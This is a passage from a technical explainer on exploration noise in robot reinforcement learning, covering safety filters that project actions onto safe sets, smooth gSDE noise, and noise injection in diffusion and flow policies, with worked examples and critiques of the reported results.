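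Five demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the spread. If positions at a given moment are Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. A small spread may also reflect the teacher's habit rather than a need for precision. Demonstrations recorded before an obstacle appeared contain no information about it. Padalkar and colleagues suggest adjusting the variance by hand where the demonstrations are a poor guide to exploration.

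### Projecting actions onto a safe set

A projection filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a filter keeps the original cart's expected next position between −0.8 and 0.8. A crash then requires an outside disturbance of at least four standard deviations. At σ = 0.2, the chance of a crash within 150 steps falls from about 80% to below 0.5%, although the noise in the middle of the track is as strong as before.

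This calculation assumes that the filter's model is correct. If actions were 1.5 times as strong as in the model, the filter would allow an action at x = 0.4 that takes the cart to the end of the track.

The filter also has to look far enough ahead. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues proposed projecting actions using a linear model of the constraint, trained beforehand. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that this method assumes the system can always avoid a violation in a single step. That assumption fails for the unstable cart with the weak motor because the cart can't recover from beyond x = 0.75. A filter that checks only the next position would let it reach 0.8, and it would then crash nine steps later even with the motor pushing inward at full force.

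In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, Gros and Zanon (2019) count an action as safe only if some backup policy could keep the system within its limits at every later step, for any disturbances within a bounded range. They propose estimating that range from the model's past prediction errors, and acknowledge that an estimate from finite data cannot guarantee safety.

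Even a perfect filter changes the noise, which can cause errors in learning. Suppose the policy's action is at an upper limit, as often happens when the reward rises towards that limit. Half the noise draws are positive, and the filter sets these to zero. The resulting noise, e = min(ε, 0), has a mean of −0.4σ and a standard deviation of 0.58σ.

Now suppose that the expected return is V + ge, where g is the slope the learner wants to know. The learner subtracts its estimate V̂ of V from each return and fits a line through zero to the remainders. With plenty of data, the fitted slope is

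g + (V − V̂) × mean(e)/mean(e²)

An error in V̂ doesn't matter without the filter, because e then has mean zero. With the filter, the last ratio is −0.8/σ, so the error changes the fitted slope. If g = 1, σ = 0.1 and V̂ is too low by 0.2, the fitted slope is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8/0.1 = −0.6. The learner then moves the action away from the limit, even though actions nearer the limit have higher returns.

Gros and Zanon correct this by fitting the line to M(e − c) instead of e. Here c estimates the mean of the filtered noise in each state, which is −0.4σ at the limit. Subtracting it makes errors in V̂ cancel again. M is proportional to the inverse of the filtered noise's variance (or covariance matrix, when there are several action dimensions). The variance at the limit is only 0.34σ², so M is about 2.9 times as large there as in the middle of the track. Without M, states near the limits would have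 too little influence on the fit.

The corrected gradient provably becomes exact as σ approaches zero. *Bias Correction in Deterministic Policy Gradient Using Robust MPC* (2021) likewise shows convergence to the true gradient when exploration stays within a small enough radius. A filter used to keep σ large can still prevent crashes, but at that scale the proofs no longer guarantee that the learner moves in the right direction.

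Projection also makes the return flat beyond the limit, as clipping at an actuator's limits does, because it maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this mapping action aliasing. If the mean action is 2σ past the limit, about 98% of draws lead to the same executed action, so the learner gets almost no information about which way to move the mean.

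A learner can treat a filter as part of the environment, or as the last layer of the policy and compute gradients through it. Aliasing, where the filter maps different intended actions to the same executed action, does more harm in the second case because the derivative of the projection is zero in the blocked direction. The usual remedy in the first case is to reduce the reward in proportion to the distance between the intended and executed actions, while in the second, a similar penalty is added to the policy's training loss. In a comparison that used these remedies, the second approach matched or outperformed the first on a range of tasks.

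Adding a filter only after training avoids these learning problems, but a policy trained without the filter may not be the best safe policy once the filter is on (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, 2020).

### Making the noise smooth over time

None of these methods prevents the wear that white noise causes within safe limits. After white noise damaged the tendons of their robot neck, Raffin and colleagues used a method they call generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE). Every n steps, the program draws a matrix Θ of Gaussian random numbers, and at each step it computes the noise as

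ε_t = Θ z(s_t)

where z(s) is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer. Until the next draw, the same state always gets the same perturbation, provided the network doesn't change. When the state changes gradually, so does the noise. With n = 1 there is a fresh draw at every step, while drawing once per episode resembles an older method from 2008. In any given state the noise is still Gaussian with a known standard deviation, so SAC and PPO can learn its scale as usual. The method needs no model of the system or its hazards, but someone has to choose n.

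Raffin and colleagues used SAC to compare several kinds of noise on four simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps each. The table gives the average return, followed in parentheses by the jerkiness of the commands during training. Jerkiness is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step.

| Noise | Half-cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
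| None | 2,562 (2.6) | 2,600 (2.0) | 1,661 (1.8) | 2,216 (1.8) |
| White | 2,994 (4.8) | 3,394 (5.1) | 2,434 (3.6) | 2,225 (3.6) |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 2,692 (2.9) | 2,849 (2.3) | 2,200 (2.1) | 2,089 (2.0) |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2,850 (4.1) | 3,459 (3.9) | 2,646 (2.4) | 2,341 (2.5) |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2,970 (3.5) | 3,160 (3.5) | 2,476 (2.0) | 2,324 (2.3) |

With n = 8, gSDE had about the same return as white noise, given the variation between runs, and was 15% to 33% less jerky. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was usually even smoother, but had lower returns.

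On the physical neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a controller with average errors of 2.7 mm and 2.9°. An existing controller based on a detailed model of the neck had errors of 1.3 mm and 2.9°. Raffin and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary noise and a filter that smoothed its commands. That policy was about as accurate as the gSDE policy, but its movements were almost twice as jittery.

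With gSDE, a four-legged robot also learned to walk in about 8 hours of interaction, and a radio-controlled car learned to drive around a track in under 30 minutes, both without a simulator. Episodes ended when the walking robot fell or a safety driver had to stop the car, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. The experiments therefore show that gSDE makes training on real robots practical and reduces wear, but not that it reduces falls or crashes.

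Smoother noise can increase that risk. Correlated noise nearly tripled the cart's spread at the same σ, and gSDE can carry the cart off the track in another way. Suppose the cart's position x is the only feature, so the noise is κx, with κ drawn every n steps. Each step then multiplies the position by 0.9 + κ instead of 0.9. If κ has a standard deviation of 0.1, about one draw in six pushes this multiplier above 1, and the cart moves away from the middle faster and faster until the next draw.

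With κ = 0.15, the distance grows by 5% a step. A cart that starts at x = 0.05 gets a first perturbation of 0.0075 and is at about 0.07 after 8 steps, but after 64 steps it has run off the track. The commands change smoothly throughout. An engineer who increases n to protect the motors should therefore start again from a small σ.

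## How is noise added to pretrained diffusion and flow policies?

Most of the methods described so far add noise to a network that outputs a single action or the mean of a Gaussian. Many robot policies trained on demonstrations, like the diffusion policy that Wang and Kantor used, instead generate each action from random numbers in several steps. Such a policy is already random without added noise, but it may never produce the actions it needs to try during later reinforcement learning.

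### From random numbers to an action

A flow policy begins with a draft action y_0, which consists of independent standard Gaussian draws. A network v then moves the draft in K steps:

y_{k+1} = y_k + v(y_k, s, t_k)/K,  t_k = k/K

The robot executes y_K. Only the initial draw is random, so the same draw in the same state always gives the same action. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between a random draw and a demonstrated action, and learns to output the action minus the draw.

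Diffusion policies also refine a random draft, often in as many as 100 steps, but they usually add fresh Gaussian noise at each step, with a scale σ_k from a fixed schedule. Both types can represent several good actions for the same state, because different random draws can lead to different actions.

Random input doesn't guarantee varied output, though. Suppose every demonstration in some state uses the action 0.5. In four steps, a well-trained flow moves a starting value of −1 to −0.625, −0.25, 0.125 and finally 0.5. Any other starting value, such as 2, also ends at 0.5.

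### Actions missing from the demonstrations

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, measure this problem by comparing the pretrained policy π with the demonstrator. The policy has demonstrator action coverage with constant γ > 0 if, for every state and action,

π(a|s) ≥ γ π_demo(a|s)

If the demonstrator uses an action 10% of the time and γ is 0.5, the policy must use it at least 5% of the time. Finding one of the demonstrator's actions then takes at most 1/γ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator.

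Plain cloning can fail this test because a small dataset may omit rare actions by chance. If the demonstrator regrasps a slipping object in 10% of cases and the data contain ten visits to that state, there is a 35% chance that none of them shows a regrasp. A clone that copies the observed frequencies then never regrasps, so no positive γ satisfies the condition. Running the clone for longer won't reveal what a regrasp would have achieved. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which at least half of all small datasets have this problem, so the learner can't match the demonstrator by improving the clone from its own episodes.

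Good coverage doesn't guarantee fast learning. It also concerns only the demonstrator's actions, and a better policy may need others.

Making the clone choose a random action occasionally, equally often in every state, does the most harm where the clone is already right. Imagine a task of 100 steps with two possible actions at each, one of which drops the object. Suppose the clone has plenty of data and always chooses correctly. Replacing 2% of its choices with random ones makes it drop the object in 63% of episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks, uniform noise must shrink almost in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of demonstrations, to keep the performance guarantee of plain cloning. The γ that uniform noise can guarantee shrinks at the same rate.

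### Letting uncertainty set the noise

Their alternative adds noise only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. If the learner initially considers all ways of behaving equally likely, Bayes' rule gives action a in state s the probability

(n(s,a) + 1)/(n(s) + A)

where n(s) counts the visits to the state, n(s,a) counts the times the demonstrator chose a there, and A is the number of possible actions. With two actions, the unseen regrasp gets a probability of 1/12 after ten visits and about 1/1,000 after a thousand.

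The theorem covers a policy that follows this rule a small fraction of the time and the clone otherwise. For episodes of H steps, its γ is about 1/(A + H) for actions the demonstrator rarely uses, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its performance guarantee is of the same order as the clone's, and no method with that guarantee can achieve a γ much larger than 1/A. The extra randomness reduces performance little because it is concentrated in states where the clone may well be wrong anyway.

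For continuous actions, suppose the demonstrator's actions in a state are Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner's prior for their mean is a standard Gaussian. The scale of the extra noise is the standard deviation of the learner's uncertainty about the mean, which is 1 with no data, 0.1 after one demonstration and 0.01 after a hundred.

A robot almost never visits the same state twice, so the practical method estimates the uncertainty with an ensemble:

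1. The program trains many simple predictors, each on a random resample of the demonstrations.
2. In each demonstrated state, it measures the covariance of their predictions.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with that covariance to the demonstrated action and trains a diffusion policy on the result.

Unlike in DART, the noise goes into the labels, so the policy learns to reproduce it. A constant scales the noise, and a value of 1 typically worked well. On one task, setting the constant too high lowered success both before and after reinforcement learning. The method relies on the predictors disagreeing where data are scarce, which neural networks don't always do.

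The main tests used two sets of simulated arm tasks, Robomimic and Libero. One way of improving the policy was to run it 2,000 times, train a critic on the successes and failures, and then have the robot sample several actions at each step and execute the one the critic rated highest. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after this procedure:

| Task | Plain clone | Same noise in every state | Posterior noise |
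|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

Posterior noise didn't noticeably harm the initial policy. It clearly outperformed uniform noise on Libero, where one network had to learn all 16 tasks. On Can and Square, the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. In one Libero task, the policy with uniform noise also handled a plate unrelated to the task.

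A further test on Lift suggests that, at least on this task, the noise helped by giving the critic more actions to choose from. Wagenmaker and colleagues had expected the wider range of actions to help by producing more informative data. They used one policy to collect the 2,000 episodes and another to propose actions to the critic afterwards. When the plain clone collected the data and the noisy policy proposed actions, success was 82.7%, as good as using the noisy policy for both. Swapping the two policies lowered success to 29.4%.

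They also trained a real WidowX arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then used 100 more attempts per task to improve it. Out of 20 tests, the plain cloned policy went from 3 successes to 5, and the policy with posterior noise went from 7 to 13. When the arm had to pick up a banana instead, the plain policy went from 2 successes to 10 and the policy with posterior noise from 4 to 16, again out of 20. Chance alone would produce a final gap this large about one time in 40 for the corn and one in 10 for the banana.

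### Noise inside the generation steps

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need each action's likelihood, meaning its probability density under the policy. A diffusion policy can reach the same action along countless denoising paths, so the action's likelihood is an integral over all of them. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) describes the likelihood as intractable because of this integral.

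*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) avoids the integral by treating each generation step as a separate decision. Each step samples the next draft of the action from a Gaussian with a known mean and a known scale σ_k, so its likelihood is easy to compute. The likelihood of the whole path is the product of the likelihoods of the steps. DPPO applies PPO to these steps and gives a reward only when the robot executes the finished action. Retraining only the last few steps is often enough. DPPO also changes the noise schedule so that the policy explores enough during training.

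A flow policy has no random steps to which this could apply. A formula for its likelihood exists, but it assumes infinitely many small steps, and the approximation gets worse as the number of steps falls. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, therefore add noise to each step:

y_{k+1} = y_k + v(y_k, s, t_k)/K + σ(y_k, s, t_k) ε_k

A second, small network outputs σ and trains together with v. The likelihood of the path is now exact for any number of steps, even one. This likelihood provably gives the correct policy gradient, even though it differs from the likelihood of the final action, because making the paths to good actions more probable also makes those actions more probable. After training, the noise network is no longer needed and the policy is deterministic again for a given start, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

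ReinFlow raised the reward of pretrained flow policies on legged robots by 135% on average and took 83% less time than DPPO. Both figures measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the learned noise scale contributed.

The effect of noise depends on the step at which it is added. In the example where every demonstration uses 0.5, the last step takes any draft to 0.5, so only noise added at that step affects the robot's action. If the demonstrations contain two actions, −0.5 and 0.5, early noise can switch the draft from one to the other, whereas late noise shifts the action slightly away from either. Early noise therefore mostly changes which demonstrated behaviour the policy chooses. This may be why Ren and colleagues found that DPPO's exploration stayed close to the demonstrations.

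Adding noise to the finished action is simpler than adding it during generation. The learner can still compute a likelihood if it stores the random numbers that went into the generator, because given those numbers, the executed action is Gaussian around the generator's output. ReinFlow with a single step does the same thing. Without the stored numbers, computing the likelihood requires integrating over all the random inputs the generator could have received.

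### FINO: noise during training

In *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Chae and colleagues (2026) add the noise before exploration starts. They pretrained a simulated four-legged robot on data that mostly showed the upper route through a maze. During later learning, the robot stayed near the start and reached the goal only by that route.

Their method, FINO, perturbs the drafts on which the flow network trains. The noise grows from nothing at the start of the generation to a standard deviation of η at the end. Instead of landing on the demonstrated actions, the trained flow spreads its output around them with standard deviation η, which is 0.1 in all the experiments, for actions between −1 and 1. (Adding noise to the network's target output instead would achieve nothing on average, because a least-squares fit learns the mean.)

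In theory, this gives the same distribution as adding noise of scale η to every demonstrated action. That uniform noise did worse than posterior noise on Libero, but it may do less harm in FINO because a second network, not the flow, controls the robot. This network learns to imitate the flow in a single step while also choosing actions that a critic rates highly, so it can avoid harmful actions that the noise introduces. Training the critic requires data with rewards, which Wagenmaker and colleagues don't assume is available.

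The likelihood of the second network's actions is also intractable, but FINO learns from the critic, so it doesn't need the likelihood. It does need the entropy, which it estimates by fitting three Gaussians to 200 sampled actions. While the robot learns, FINO samples several candidate actions and picks one at random, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly. The published rule strengthens this weighting when the entropy falls below a target, whereas SAC would increase the randomness.

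Shin and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that adds Gaussian noise to the action and scales it according to the entropy. The table gives success rates in per cent after 500,000 steps of online learning, each averaged over five tasks with ten seeds. (The detailed results list a method called "direct noise", which appears to be the entropy-scaled one.)

| Simulated tasks | FINO | FINO without training noise | Entropy-scaled action noise |
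|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze | 97 | 53 | 57 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 99 | 98 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 79 | 76 | 69 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 77 | 69 | 72 |
| Arm moving cubes | 79 | 70 | 72 |
| Arm pressing buttons | 56 | 44 | 48 |

Training noise added 43 points in the medium humanoid maze and between 1 and 12 elsewhere. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because results on individual tasks varied by 20 or 30 points. FINO also did better than adding constant Gaussian noise to the action, even when the constant-noise method kept the candidates and the entropy rule. Shin and colleagues report no results for other values of η, so the experiments support this way of adding noise but don't show that 0.1 is the best scale.

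### When the likelihood leaves out some of the noise

PPO limits each update using the ratio of an action's likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one. If the ratio moves too far from 1, PPO stops pushing it further away. The ratio is wrong if the robot's actions contain noise that the likelihood formula leaves out.

Suppose the formula uses a standard deviation of 0.1, but external noise raises the true value to 0.3. The robot executes an action of 0.3, which turns out well, and an update would move the mean from 0 to 0.05. The formula gives a probability ratio of about 4, far above a typical limit of 1.2, so the action doesn't contribute to the PPO update. With the true standard deviation, the ratio is 1.17, which is within the limit.

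Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, discuss this mismatch for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They cite π_RL, a 2025 method, as an example of reinforcement learning that improves flow-based models of this kind in familiar conditions, but warn that such training often makes a model less robust when the camera or the objects move. They also argue that fixed-scale noise is inconsistent with PPO because it doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, but this goes too far. DPPO's σ_k is also fixed, and PPO's probability ratio is still correct because σ_k is part of the likelihood. The drawback of a fixed scale is that the learner can't adjust it.

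Their remedy, SCAN, combines external noise with a learned noise scale that depends on the geometry of the scene:

σ = σ_min + ln(1 + exp(σ_learned − σ_min))

The floor σ_min keeps the noise from collapsing early in training. A schedule changes the floor over the first 80 of 100 training steps, until all the randomness comes from the learned part, which PPO's ratio includes. Despite its name, σ_learned can't be a standard deviation, because with a floor of 0.05 it has to be about −2.9 to give a total of 0.1. Since the floor is known, the program could also use the total σ in the likelihood from the start, which would remove the mismatch between the sampled noise and the likelihood without waiting for the schedule.

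The evidence for SCAN is weak. On simulated tasks with shifted cameras and starting positions, the full system succeeded 83.75% of the time, compared with 83.00% when ordinary learned noise replaced SCAN. With two seeds and about 800 test episodes per figure, the standard error of this difference is nearly 2 points, although Pan and colleagues call the difference a clear drop. Also removing the detailed step-by-step rewards lowered success to 77.5%, below the 81% of the original model without any reinforcement learning. A model with the same geometric features reached 83.25% before reinforcement learning. The evidence for learned noise over external noise is more convincing, because learned noise did better with both sparse and detailed rewards.

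### Accidents on real robots

None of these results includes a count of collisions or other unsafe events on a real robot. FINO and SA-VLA were tested only in simulation. Ren and colleagues ran a policy on real hardware, but they had trained it in simulation, so exploration put no robot at risk. Wagenmaker and colleagues collected data with a real arm but reported only how often it succeeded, which doesn't distinguish a harmless miss from a hard knock against the table.

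Accident counts would be especially useful for posterior noise, because this noise is largest where demonstrations are scarce. PI-SRL, by contrast, switches its noise off in unfamiliar states. A robot arm that mishandles a banana can try again, but if the unfamiliar states are close to a failure state, the noise that improves coverage also makes a crash more likely.
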